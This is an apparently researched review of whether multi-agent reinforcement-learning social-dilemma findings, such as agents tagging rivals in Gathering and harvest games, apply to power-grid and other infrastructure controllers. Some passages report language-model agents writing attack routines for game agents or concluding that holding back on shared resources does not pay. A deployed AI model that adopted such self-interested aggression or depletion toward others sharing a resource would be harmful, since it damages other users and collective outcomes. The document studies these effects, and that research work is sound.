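# Do gridworld social-dilemma results apply to real automated infrastructure controllers?

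## Gathering games, infrastructure controllers and what it means for a result to transfer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts toward the actions that scored higher. Researchers use it to study how several learning programs behave when they share a scarce resource. Much of that work takes place in gridworlds, simulated worlds of squares in which software agents move, collect rewards and affect one another. Engineers use the same family of methods to train some infrastructure controllers, meaning software that sets equipment or submits bids for a physical network without a person deciding each step. Power grids, cooling plants, mobile networks, internet links and electricity markets all have such controllers, though many follow fixed rules instead of learning.

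In some gridworlds, agents that compete for scarce rewards learn to attack one another. Asking whether controllers on a shared network would do anything similar requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and control engineering, and a clear idea of what it would mean for the result to transfer.

### How a gridworld agent works

A standard example is Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, and their set-up illustrates each part of an agent.

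At every time step, an agent receives an observation, the part of the world it can sense. In Gathering, this is a coloured window reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. The agent then takes one of eight actions: four steps, two turns, firing the beam, or standing still. It receives a reward of 1 for an apple and nothing for hitting its rival, so firing benefits it only by helping it collect more apples. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions.

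Nobody writes that policy by hand. The agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that follows if it takes action a on seeing s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next observation, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available to the agent there, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The term in brackets is the gap between the agent's previous estimate and the one supported by the reward and next observation. The agent acts entirely at random at the start of training. The share of random actions then falls to one in ten, and the rest of the time the agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

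The remaining symbol, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each time step of delay. Leibo and colleagues set it to 0.99 by default, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. The discount factor thus determines the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it considers the consequences of an action. A common rule of thumb puts the horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, here 100. Unlike a step in a game, a controller's step has a fixed length in seconds. A hundred steps take under seven minutes for a controller that acts every four seconds, and more than eight hours for one that acts every five minutes.

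### When a situation is a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, but each has a reason to defect. The survey *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) attributes the problem to interdependence, because choices that are rational for each individual can lead to poor outcomes for the group.

With two parties and two choices there are four payoffs. R is the reward each party gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues use four conditions:

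1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the only one to cooperate.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting or being exploited.
4. T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear, or both.

Three classic games satisfy them, each with a different motive for defection. The payoffs below are the ones that Leibo and colleagues print.

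| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |

Any remedy for defection has to account for the motive. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* points out that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria in Stag Hunt, so neither party gains by changing course alone. Parties who trust each other to cooperate therefore have no reason to defect. Trust is not enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each party does better by defecting even if the other cooperates.

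If two controllers earn the same reward from every outcome, greed cannot arise, because T then equals S and the second condition puts S below R. Fear still can, because both controllers may be worse off when only one cooperates than when neither does. If the controllers' rewards come only from dividing a fixed quantity, the first condition fails because cooperation creates nothing extra to share. A social dilemma in which the parties' rewards differ is mixed-motive, meaning their interests partly agree and partly conflict.

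In a gridworld, the labels "cooperate" and "defect" have to apply to whole policies, because no single action amounts to defection. Leibo and colleagues choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperation, those above the upper one as defection, and those in between as neither. They then play the policies against one another and average the long-term rewards to get R, P, S and T. If these values meet the four conditions, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

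Engineers could run the same procedure on controllers, but they would first have to choose a measure of aggression. In Gathering, beam use is a convenient proxy. On a physical network, aggression would be an action that disables or displaces a rival user of a resource, and commands to a battery or a pump are not labelled by whether they do this.

### Four layers of infrastructure control

Controllers also differ from gridworld agents in having other controllers above and below them. The electricity grid shows the arrangement most clearly.

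Protection systems are at the bottom. They are fixed devices that disconnect equipment when voltage, current or another quantity leaves its safe range. A typical one is a relay that opens a circuit breaker. They act too fast for an operator to intervene. When a 230-kilovolt line in eastern North America had six faults in a row on 10 July 2024, protection cleared each one in 42 to 66 milliseconds, according to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*, an account of a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Messages between such devices have to be even faster. A technical paper from the relay manufacturer SEL gives 3 milliseconds as the maximum delay for a trip message under IEC 61850, the international standard for substation communication.

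Regulating loops hold a measured quantity near a target by making constant small corrections, as a generator's governor does. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares the governor to a car's cruise control. When the grid's frequency falls below 60 hertz, the governor feeds more energy to the turbine, and when the frequency rises, it feeds less. It measures frequency locally and acts without outside instruction, in milliseconds to seconds. Governors stop a fall in frequency but do not bring it back to 60 hertz.

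That job belongs to a supervisory controller, which chooses setpoints, the target values that it gives to lower control loops. On the grid the usual one is automatic generation control. It works from telemetry, meaning measurements sent from equipment to controllers or operators, which typically arrives every two to six seconds, and it restores balance over one to ten minutes. Its central calculation is short. Leaving out a correction for meter error, a region's area control error is

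ACE = (actual − scheduled net outflow) − 10B (actual − scheduled frequency)

where B, a negative number, expresses how much the region must help to steady the frequency. NERC works an example. A region with a B of −50 megawatts per 0.1 hertz has bought 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, while the frequency stands slightly high at 60.01 hertz. The first term is −10 and the second adds 5, so the region is 5 megawatts short of its obligation. There is no reward in this calculation, no learning and no forecast of what a neighbour will do. Other supervisory controllers have more room for choice. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a learned policy on a real industrial site that decides when storage charges or discharges and whether a combined heat and power unit runs.

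Market bidding is the top layer. In Australia's national market, generators offer quantities of electricity at stated prices. Every five minutes, the operator's dispatch engine ranks the offers from lowest to highest price and selects the lowest-cost mix that meets expected demand, as explained in the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) guide *Coordinating the dispatch of power across the national electricity market*. AEMC's *Five Minute Settlement Final Determination* changed the payment interval from 30 minutes to five to match. This is the only layer where rivalry is part of the design, since a generator that undercuts another takes its sale.

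Engineers deliberately design the layers of frequency control to act on different timescales. Kërçi, Vaca and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Frequency Control in Power Systems*, say each layer is separated from the next by roughly a factor of ten, and credit the hierarchy with preventing control interactions and unwanted oscillations. Where the separation breaks down, control loops can interact in ways that cause dynamic instability, meaning growing or persistent oscillation, whatever their goals. The paper nevertheless proposes removing the middle of the hierarchy on grids with many solar, wind and battery inverters. Fast primary control would handle the first few minutes and a real-time energy market would handle the rest, up to about an hour, which would put market bids directly above the regulating loops.

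Learned policies are unevenly spread across these layers. Researchers have tried them on voltage regulation, frequency control, demand response (shifting customers' use of power) and energy storage, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026). They have also tried them on bidding. But *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes deployment in real power systems as limited, with safety as a fundamental barrier, because breaching a line or voltage limit can set off a cascade of failures.

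The models that industrial sites run are often more limited than a policy. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, describes established and potential uses at each level. Some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a known safe state. At the supervisory levels, models mostly warn of faults, predict maintenance needs or make recommendations, and a person or a conventional program still chooses the action. CISA also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The most relevant layers here are therefore supervisory control and bidding. Regulating loops are an active research area, and the protection layer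 beneath them is fixed.

### Size, direction and mechanism

In social science, whether a result transfers is a question of external validity. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for experimenters, defines this as whether a causal relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and outcomes.

Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, distinguish two strengths of external validity. A mechanism has exact external validity if an otherwise identical experiment in another setting would show an effect of the same size. It has sign-congruent external validity if the effect would have the same sign, whatever its size. Exact external validity implies sign-congruent external validity, but not vice versa.

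Both definitions assume that the studies share a mechanism. A game about apples and a power network may not share one, so whether the mechanism transfers has to be treated as a separate question. Slough and Tyson's earlier *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* (2024) also makes causal mechanisms central to whatever carries across contexts.

Claims about a result's size, direction and mechanism can hold or fail separately, as an invented case shows. Suppose that agents in some game fire twice as often when the supply of apples halves. The claim about size would be that halving the spare capacity on a power line doubles the rate at which controllers displace one another. The claim about direction is only that less capacity means more displacement. The claim about mechanism is that displacing a rival frees its share of the resource, and that a learner with a long enough horizon discovers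 this. If every controller's output had a hard cap, displacement might stay near zero however scarce capacity became, and the prediction about size would fail badly. The incentive would remain, and displacement would rise if someone loosened the cap.

An effect in the same direction as the gridworld's can also mislead, because it may have a different cause. Controllers on a crowded network may disturb one another more as capacity shrinks because their control loops interact, even though none of them gains from it. The cause would then be dynamic instability rather than incentives, and the fix would be to retune the loops.

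Slough and Tyson show that two studies can tell us about external validity only if they are harmonized, meaning they make the same comparison and measure the outcome in the same way. Otherwise, a difference in results may come from the research designs alone. A gridworld study that counts beam shots and a power-grid simulation that records volts fall far short of that standard. Comparing magnitudes between them means little, and comparing signs requires an argument that the two measures track the same thing. The case for transfer therefore depends mostly on whether each link of the mechanism is present in the controller's world.

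### What differs between the game and the network

The links between Gathering and real controllers depend first on reward. An agent in Gathering is rewarded only for the apples it collects, whereas a controller is rewarded for whatever its engineers specify. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated grid tasks for reinforcement learning, includes tasks with and without rivals. In one task, the reward is the negative of the energy lost in the network, and breaches of voltage limits are recorded separately as safety violations. A controller minimising total losses has no rival to displace. In another task, five generation companies bid against one another over a 24-hour day, so each has four rivals it could displace.

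Learning may also stop when operation begins. A deployed policy can be fixed, retrained at intervals, or continually learning as it runs. A fixed policy can retain harmful behavior from training, but it cannot learn new harmful behavior during operation.

Transfer also depends on whether the agents trained together. The agents in Gathering did, and Leibo and colleagues had each one treat the other as a slowly changing part of its environment, so whatever an agent learned about the other came from long exposure to it. Controllers on a real network may be developed independently by different parties and first interact in operation. A learned strategy for exploiting or cooperating with a training partner may not work with a controller the agent has never encountered.

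A controller's planning horizon and observations affect what its policy can learn, even without a rival. The policy at the industrial site did not exploit swings in energy prices. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* attributes this mainly to three design choices: observations without forecasts, a reward that gave too little weight to long-term cost, and a discount factor that undervalued future rewards. Acting strategically against a neighbouring controller would be harder, because the policy would also have to detect it. A Gathering agent can see a rival that comes into view. The devices in *PowerZooJax* observe their own state and voltage, the voltages at neighbouring connection points and a compact summary of the whole system, so they can detect another controller only through its effect on the voltage.

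Finally, the controllers in these tasks can take only limited actions, and none has a beam. A simulated battery sets its active and reactive power, and a solar inverter can cut its output or adjust its reactive power, so either can harm a neighbour only through the shared wires. Engineers may add a shield, a check that blocks or replaces a learned controller's action when it would break a stated limit, and protection systems still operate underneath. These limits narrow what a hostile policy could do, but a controller that pushed the local voltage far enough could in principle still get a neighbour disconnected, because a protection relay responds to the voltage at its own terminals regardless of what caused it.

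## What the gridworld experiments found

The claim that learning agents attack one another over scarce resources goes back to a 2017 paper by Leibo and colleagues. The paper contains three experiments: one on Gathering, one on a hunting game called Wolfpack, and one that varied the agents instead of the games. Later researchers changed the game, the learning algorithm or the type of agent, and retested only some of the original results.

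### Gathering in detail

When an agent in Gathering collects an apple, the apple disappears and grows back after a fixed number of steps. Agents can also fire a beam that tags a rival after two hits, removing it from the game for a fixed number of steps. Tagging earns no reward, and the attacker loses some collecting time while aiming.

The experimenters set how long apples take to regrow and how long a removed agent stays out of the game. Slow regrowth makes apples scarce. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "cost of conflict." That term is accurate for the removed agent, but a longer removal also gives the remaining agent more time to collect apples without competition.

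Both agents learn at the same time, each with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the values Q(s, a). Each network is small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and training runs for 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes. Each agent learns from random samples of its recent experience. By default, it stores the last 100,000 steps, or roughly 100 episodes.

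Leibo and colleagues measure aggression by counting beam actions and dividing by the time both agents are in play. Without that division, long removals would make agents seem less aggressive, because an agent has no target while the other is off the map.

### Scarcity, removal time and the resulting dilemma

Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or removals lasted a long time, and were less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further learning changed how often an agent fired, the rate almost always increased.

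Leibo and colleagues then applied their test for a social dilemma. They treated policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They ran one-episode matches between these policies and used the results to build a separate payoff table for each combination of regrowth time and removal time.

Some combinations produced no dilemma, and most of the others produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, where both greed and fear favor aggression. The greed is the temptation to remove the rival and take every apple. The fear is of doing worse by staying peaceful against an aggressive agent than by fighting back. A peaceful agent does worse because it never has time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone.

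In these matches, a cooperator met a defector that had trained under different conditions, and at least one of them played in conditions it had not trained in. The payoffs therefore come from fixed policies moved to a new setting, as an engineer might move a controller tuned on one network to another. The aggression scores come from co-trained agents, which learned in one another's presence.

### Wolfpack, where cooperation is the harder skill

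In Wolfpack, two agents called wolves chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The premise is that a lone wolf risks losing the carcass to scavengers, while two can protect it.

Defection here means hunting alone. Leibo and colleagues score it as two minus the average number of wolves per capture, so a pair that always hunts together scores 0 and a pair that never does scores 1. Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the distance that counted as "together" was longer. They learned two ways to do this. Either the wolves met first and then hunted as a pair, or the first wolf to find the prey waited for its partner.

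The payoff tables from Wolfpack included all three classic games: Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. Gathering and Wolfpack can therefore have the same kind of payoffs, but they differ in which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, aggression is harder because the agent has to track a moving rival and aim at it, while collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on the rival. Cooperation is harder in Wolfpack, where a pair has to coordinate but a lone hunter can ignore its partner.

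### Horizon, stored experience and network size

The third experiment changed one property of the agents at a time.

Agents with a higher discount factor, and so a longer horizon, defected more readily in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this happens in Gathering because tagging benefits the tagger only later, through apples collected while the rival is away. But when apples grew back very quickly, even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack, because one agent could not collect apples as fast as they appeared and so had nothing to gain from being alone.

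Agents that stored 1,000,000 steps of experience instead of 100,000 defected less in both games. The suggested reason in Gathering is that extra experience improves dodging the beam more than aiming it. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but less inclined to hunt alone in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks' ability to learn the harder skill in each game, which is attacking in Gathering and cooperating in Wolfpack.

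These explanations fit the curves, but the paper has no separate test of them. One test would be to give the agents a beam that needs no aiming. If small networks then became as aggressive as large ones, the difficulty of aiming would be the likely cause of the original difference.

### The six predictions

Applied to controllers that share a resource, the results become six predictions:

1. Scarcity raises aggression.
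2. A longer removal of the rival raises aggression.
3. A longer horizon raises aggression.
4. Greater learning capacity raises aggression where attacking is the harder skill, and lowers it where cooperating is the harder skill.
5. More experience of the other agent lowers aggression.
6. Attacks emerge although nothing rewards them directly.

All six predictions give the direction of an effect, not its size. Two of them also need care. The second half of prediction 4 goes beyond its evidence, because it was lone hunting that became less common in Wolfpack. A wolf that hunts alone deprives its partner of a reward but does not disable that partner.

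The effect in prediction 5 comes from a larger store of past experience, not from longer training. Longer training also exposes an agent to more of its rival's behaviour, but in Gathering it left aggression unchanged or raised it. An operator therefore could not rely on prediction 5 to conclude that running two controllers side by side for longer would make them less aggressive.

### The harvest game

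In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) kept the beam and the apples but changed how apples grow. In their harvest game, an apple regrows only if other apples remain within two squares. The chance of regrowth per step is 1% with one or two apples nearby, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more than four. Agents that strip a patch bare therefore lose it for the rest of the episode. Twelve agents play at once, each with its own deep Q-network. Hitting an agent with the beam removes it for 25 steps but, as before, earns no reward.

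Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful, and the agents found no benefit in tagging one another and soon stopped. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map partway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From about episode 1,500, they began tagging one another again.

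The agents first began tagging rivals when apples were very scarce and removing a rival left a few more for the attacker. With further training, they also tagged rivals when apples were more and more abundant. These results support prediction 1 on how aggression begins but complicate it on how aggression continues. A continually learning controller might likewise keep what it learned during a shortage even after spare capacity is restored.

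In the game Perolat and colleagues used, the agents themselves cause scarcity. The researchers saw scarcity rise, and then tagging, within a single training run. Leibo and colleagues set the supply of apples themselves and compared separate runs, which is a cleaner test of whether scarcity increases tagging.

The fighting helped the group. It removed agents for 25 steps at a time, which left fewer of them harvesting, so the apples could recover and total collection returned to slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. This benefit depends on regrowth, however. Internet link capacity that goes unused in one second is lost, so displacing one user saves nothing for the next second.

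In another version, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It took over a small territory, kept the others out, and harvested more than they did while keeping its own apples healthy. When all twelve could tag, how unequal the results were depended on the map's layout. In walled regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the reward for a long time, but extra entrances removed that advantage.

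Perolat and colleagues also compared the returns of tagging and non-tagging policies for every mix of the two. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent did better by tagging no matter how many others tagged, so the only stable outcome was for everyone to tag. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag. The choice to tag is therefore itself a social dilemma in the harvest game, as it is in Gathering.

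*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) calls the harvest game Gathering, which can mislead readers. It uses the game as a benchmark for game-solving methods and does not retest any of the six predictions.

### Newer algorithms and shared rewards

The early experiments all used deep Q-networks, so their results might have been specific to that algorithm. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on nine games with more recent methods, chiefly proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from estimates of Q. The games include three versions of the harvest game. In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river. In Coop Mining, agents can dig iron alone or more valuable gold together. In Gift Refinement, tokens gain value when an agent gives them away.

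Agents that learned only from their own rewards did poorly in most of these games. The researchers then let agents exchange part of their rewards. An agent among n players keeps a share s of its own reward and receives an equal part of what the others give away:

U = s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others' rewards

They describe each setting by a ratio: how much an agent gains when another player is rewarded, compared with what it gains from the same reward of its own. A ratio of 0 is pure self-interest and a ratio of 1 is a common reward. The mean returns for five of the games were:

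| Game | 0 (own reward) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (common reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Selfish learning leads to poor collective results under a newer algorithm too. How much reward sharing is needed to fix this depends heavily on the game. In Coop Mining, it was enough for each agent to weight other players' rewards a quarter as much as its own. The open harvest map needed a fully common reward, and the map with separate rooms needed less sharing. In Clean Up, a fully common reward did worse than a half-shared one. Guo and colleagues attribute this to two known problems with common rewards: an agent cannot easily tell which of its own actions helped,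 and it can benefit from others' work while doing nothing. Giving every controller on a network the same objective removes the incentive to act selfishly but may introduce both problems.

The damage a single defector could do also varied by map. On the open harvest map, one selfish agent did severe damage by taking the last apple in a patch that the others had left to regrow. On the two-room map, severe damage required more than one defector, because a lone defector that had emptied one room had to find its way into the other.

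SocialJax provides little evidence for or against the six predictions, because its nine games include neither Gathering nor Wolfpack. Its behavioural measures also count things like apples left standing and river squares cleaned, not beam shots.

### Exploration and shared policies

Cooperation can also break down when incentives stay the same. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put 900 stationary agents on a 30-by-30 lattice. At every step, each agent cooperates or defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators each get 1 and two defectors each get 0. If only one defects, it gets 1 + D and the other gets −D, so a larger D makes the dilemma harsher. All the agents use and train a single Q-network, whose only input is what the agent and its four neighbours did on the previous step.

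Agents explore by choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). The temperature τ starts high, so choices are nearly random, and falls over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then stop learning and measure cooperation for 5,000 steps, at the same fixed temperature in every run.

Cooperation fell steadily as exploration during training increased, and fell further when D was larger. The final measurement used the same temperature for every network, so random actions during measurement cannot explain the difference. The trained policy itself was less cooperative, and would remain so if frozen. As exploration increased, the estimated values of cooperating and defecting moved closer together, and they were almost equal at the highest exploration levels. Training converged normally, but to a policy with little preference between the two actions.

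Weng and Lee blame the shared network, which has to learn from the changing behaviour of 900 agents without any information on how far training has progressed. Two interventions support this explanation. When they added the exploration level and the stage of training to the network's input, cooperation stayed stable as exploration rose. When they randomly split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, the range of payoffs that sustained cooperation shrank less under heavy exploration.

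The second result is weaker than it looks because the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with. Weng and Lee had to define collapse as falling below 15% cooperation for the grouped agents, compared with 55% for the fully shared network. Sharing one network seems to make cooperation fragile, but it also led to more cooperation.

Too much exploration can also prevent cooperation between just two players. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), Q-learners never reached cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.2, and lower rates made it more likely.

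For infrastructure, these results add a cause of poor cooperation that the six predictions do not cover. A manufacturer that trained one network for a fleet of identical devices would have a setup like Weng and Lee's. Controllers from separate manufacturers would not share a network, so they would avoid this failure, although each could still have its own problems with exploration.

### Retests of the six predictions

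Prediction 6 has the best support. Unrewarded attacks appeared in Gathering and again in the harvest game, which had different rules and six times as many agents. A third, less convincing case comes from *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), in which two language models wrote programs for ten Gathering agents and tried to improve them over three rounds. The models received either the average reward per agent alone or that average plus measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

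In the reward-only condition, a representative program gave each agent a strip of territory and included a routine that fired at close rivals and chased wounded ones. In the condition with extra measures, a representative program divided the map by walking distance and never fired. Combat brought no gain, since the better of the two models scored 4.58 apples per step with reward alone and 4.59 with the extra measures.

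All ten agents ran the same program and the score was their average, so attacking could not raise the score by moving apples from one agent to another. The instructions also named the game, described the beam as a way to remove rivals, and supplied functions for aiming it. The combat code may therefore come more from text about such games in the model's training data than from any incentive the model discovered. Gallego's result shows that the method used to generate a controller can introduce attacks, a different route from the trial and error in prediction 6.

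The harvest game partly supports Prediction 1. Experiments with language-model agents have mixed results and measure things other than attacks. In *The Energy Society* (2026), halving the number of available jobs from 12 to 6 per round had mixed effects, and agents spent less energy per round on average. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) is closer to an infrastructure problem. Its devices decide independently at each step whether to use a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how many others want it. When capacity was scarce, mixing different models and adding reinforcement learning made overload worse. The overload came from devices trying to use the resource at the same time, not from attacks, so it is closer to congestion than to aggression.

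Support for Prediction 3 comes from Leibo and colleagues' work on games in which agents can remove one another. Most of the evidence from other games contradicts it. Q-learners with reputations cooperated much more at higher discount factors in *Emergence of cooperation* (2026). Most of the language models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) did the same in a donation game with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) found both effects in one model. From some starting points, Q-learners in a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated only above a critical discount factor, but their tendency to cooperate dropped again as the factor approached 1.

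In these games a patient agent can benefit from a partner's future cooperation, whereas in Gathering it benefits from the partner's absence. The direction of prediction 3 therefore depends on what the delayed reward is. Comparisons between studies are also risky because, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a reported cooperation rate reflects the discount factor and the agent's design at least as much as the learning algorithm.

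Prediction 4 also lacks a direct retest. Perolat and colleagues pitted large networks against small ones, and discount factors of 0.99 against 0.9, but their diagrams compare the two types' returns, not how often each type tags. The nearest recent evidence is from *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight current language models on a harvest game with hidden rules. Teams of five copies of the same model played five trials of up to 400 steps. Every team exhausted the apples in every trial. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, kept its orchard productive much longer than the others because it inferred that it should wait for apples to regrow.

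Restraint is the harder skill in that game, so the result agrees with the second half of prediction 4. The evidence is weak because it covers only three sampled settings per model, and the models differ in far more than capacity. The agents also became less restrained with experience. The orchard lasted longest in the second trial, and from the third trial on, almost all of the Claude agents had concluded that holding back did not benefit them. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

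The only evidence for predictions 2 and 5 comes from the 2017 paper. Perolat and colleagues and Gallego both fixed the removal time at 25 steps, so neither study can show the effect of a longer removal. None of the later experiments varied the amount of stored experience while keeping the rest of the agent the same. The *OpenSocialJax* agents became less restrained as they learned from the behaviour of others over repeated trials, which is another reason to apply prediction 5 only to the size of a learner's memory.

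## Theory: when controllers face a social dilemma

The six predictions come from games in which one agent can gain at another's expense, but both do worse if they fight. They apply to a pair of controllers only if the controllers' own rewards have a similar structure. Researchers can check this by testing the controllers' payoffs against the four social dilemma conditions, as Leibo and colleagues did for Gathering, which fails the test at some settings. The controllers' payoffs must come from the reward function that engineers actually wrote.

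With more than two controllers, the conditions depend on how many of the others cooperate. In the version Guo and colleagues use, greed means that a controller gets a higher payoff by defecting than by cooperating when most of the others cooperate, and fear means that it does so when few of them cooperate. Researchers plot both payoffs against the number of other cooperators in a Schelling diagram.

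Judging from the design of the system without doing the check is risky. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) studies Externality Mushrooms, a five-agent game that looks like a dilemma. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives a reward of 2, split equally among all five. Agents that learned from scratch alongside four others ate red mushrooms almost exclusively and did badly. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones later gets a share of the reward when others eat the new growth. A purely selfish agent would have done better to eat green, but the agents never learned this because the benefit arrives many steps later. An operator who sees several controllers doing badly together therefore cannot conclude that their incentives conflict, because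 the controllers may just have learned poorly.

The test does not apply to protection systems, because they have no reward and their response is fixed. In the other three layers, whether controllers face a social dilemma depends on who owns them, what each one's reward measures, and whether one can gain from another's loss.

### One owner, one objective

A utility that runs a fleet of batteries, or a company that runs its own cooling plant, can give every controller the same reward, which rules out greed because no controller can gain at another's expense. Automatic generation control within one region is similar, because a single operator works from a single error signal.

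Controllers that share a payoff can still fail to coordinate. In a two-player example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, both players get 8 if both choose the first action, 0 if both choose the second, and −12 if they differ. A central planner would choose the first action for both. Two controllers that learn separately can get stuck at 0, because if either switches alone, both get −12.

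These payoffs meet all four conditions, with fear as the only reason to defect. But they give no reason to predict attacks, because neither controller can gain by harming the other. Wolfpack is a better model here than Gathering, since the difficulty is learning to act together. Of the six predictions, only the second half of prediction 4, that cooperation is the harder skill, has an obvious counterpart in this case.

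### Separate objectives that meet through the wires

Regulating loops often belong to different owners and affect one another through shared equipment. Solar inverters, for example, can raise or lower the local voltage by adjusting their reactive power, and many do so using only their own voltage reading. *Signal-Anticipation in Local Voltage Control in Distribution Systems* (2018) compares inverters that take the voltage as given with inverters that anticipate how their own action will change it. Anticipation makes the interaction between inverters a game with a single Nash equilibrium, which is also the optimum of a global optimization problem. The inverters converge to this equilibrium from any starting point.

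Inverters that take the voltage as given need stricter conditions to settle. If those conditions aren't met, the voltage may keep swinging even though no inverter benefits. This is dynamic instability, which changing the rewards would not fix.

Games of this well-behaved kind often have a potential. A potential is a single function Φ that tracks every player's incentives at once. If player i alone switches from action a to action a′ while the others keep playing b, then

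change in i's payoff = Φ(a′, b) − Φ(a, b)

In a potential game, any player who improves their own payoff also raises a function shared by all players, and when no player can raise it further alone, they are at a Nash equilibrium. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on controlling AI agents that reviews this literature, traces the idea to Rosenthal's 1973 work on congestion games, in which players share facilities and their payoffs depend on how many others use them. Monderer and Shapley introduced the general class of potential games in 1996. In 2022 Leonardos and colleagues extended it to games that unfold over time, called Markov potential games, and proved that agents reach a Nash equilibrium when each follows the gradient of its own reward.

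A potential function guarantees that learning settles, but the outcome may be a bad one. The Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, has a potential function, Φ. With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues give, Φ rises by 1 when one player defects and by another 1 when the second follows, so it is highest at mutual defection. Engineers who prove that their system is a potential game therefore still have to check what the potential measures.

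Brock, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinating Distributed Energy Resources with Nodal Pricing in Distribution Networks*, model separately owned batteries and other devices on a local grid. Each owner's controller maximises the owner's benefit minus the electricity bill. The grid operator sets the price at each connection point equal to the cost that one more unit of consumption there would cause, including line losses and voltage deviations. They prove that this is a Markov potential game. Its potential is the owners' total benefit minus the network's cost, except for an extra term due to market power, which is each owner's ability to shift its own price.

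On a standard 18-bus test network with one battery per customer, the selfish equilibrium was almost as good as the best joint policy, although that extra term could in principle pull it far from the social optimum. The equilibrium was also at least 8% better than the outcome under a price that ignored the network. However, Brock and colleagues computed the equilibrium centrally and assumed that real owners would find it, and their model has no limits on how much power a line can carry.

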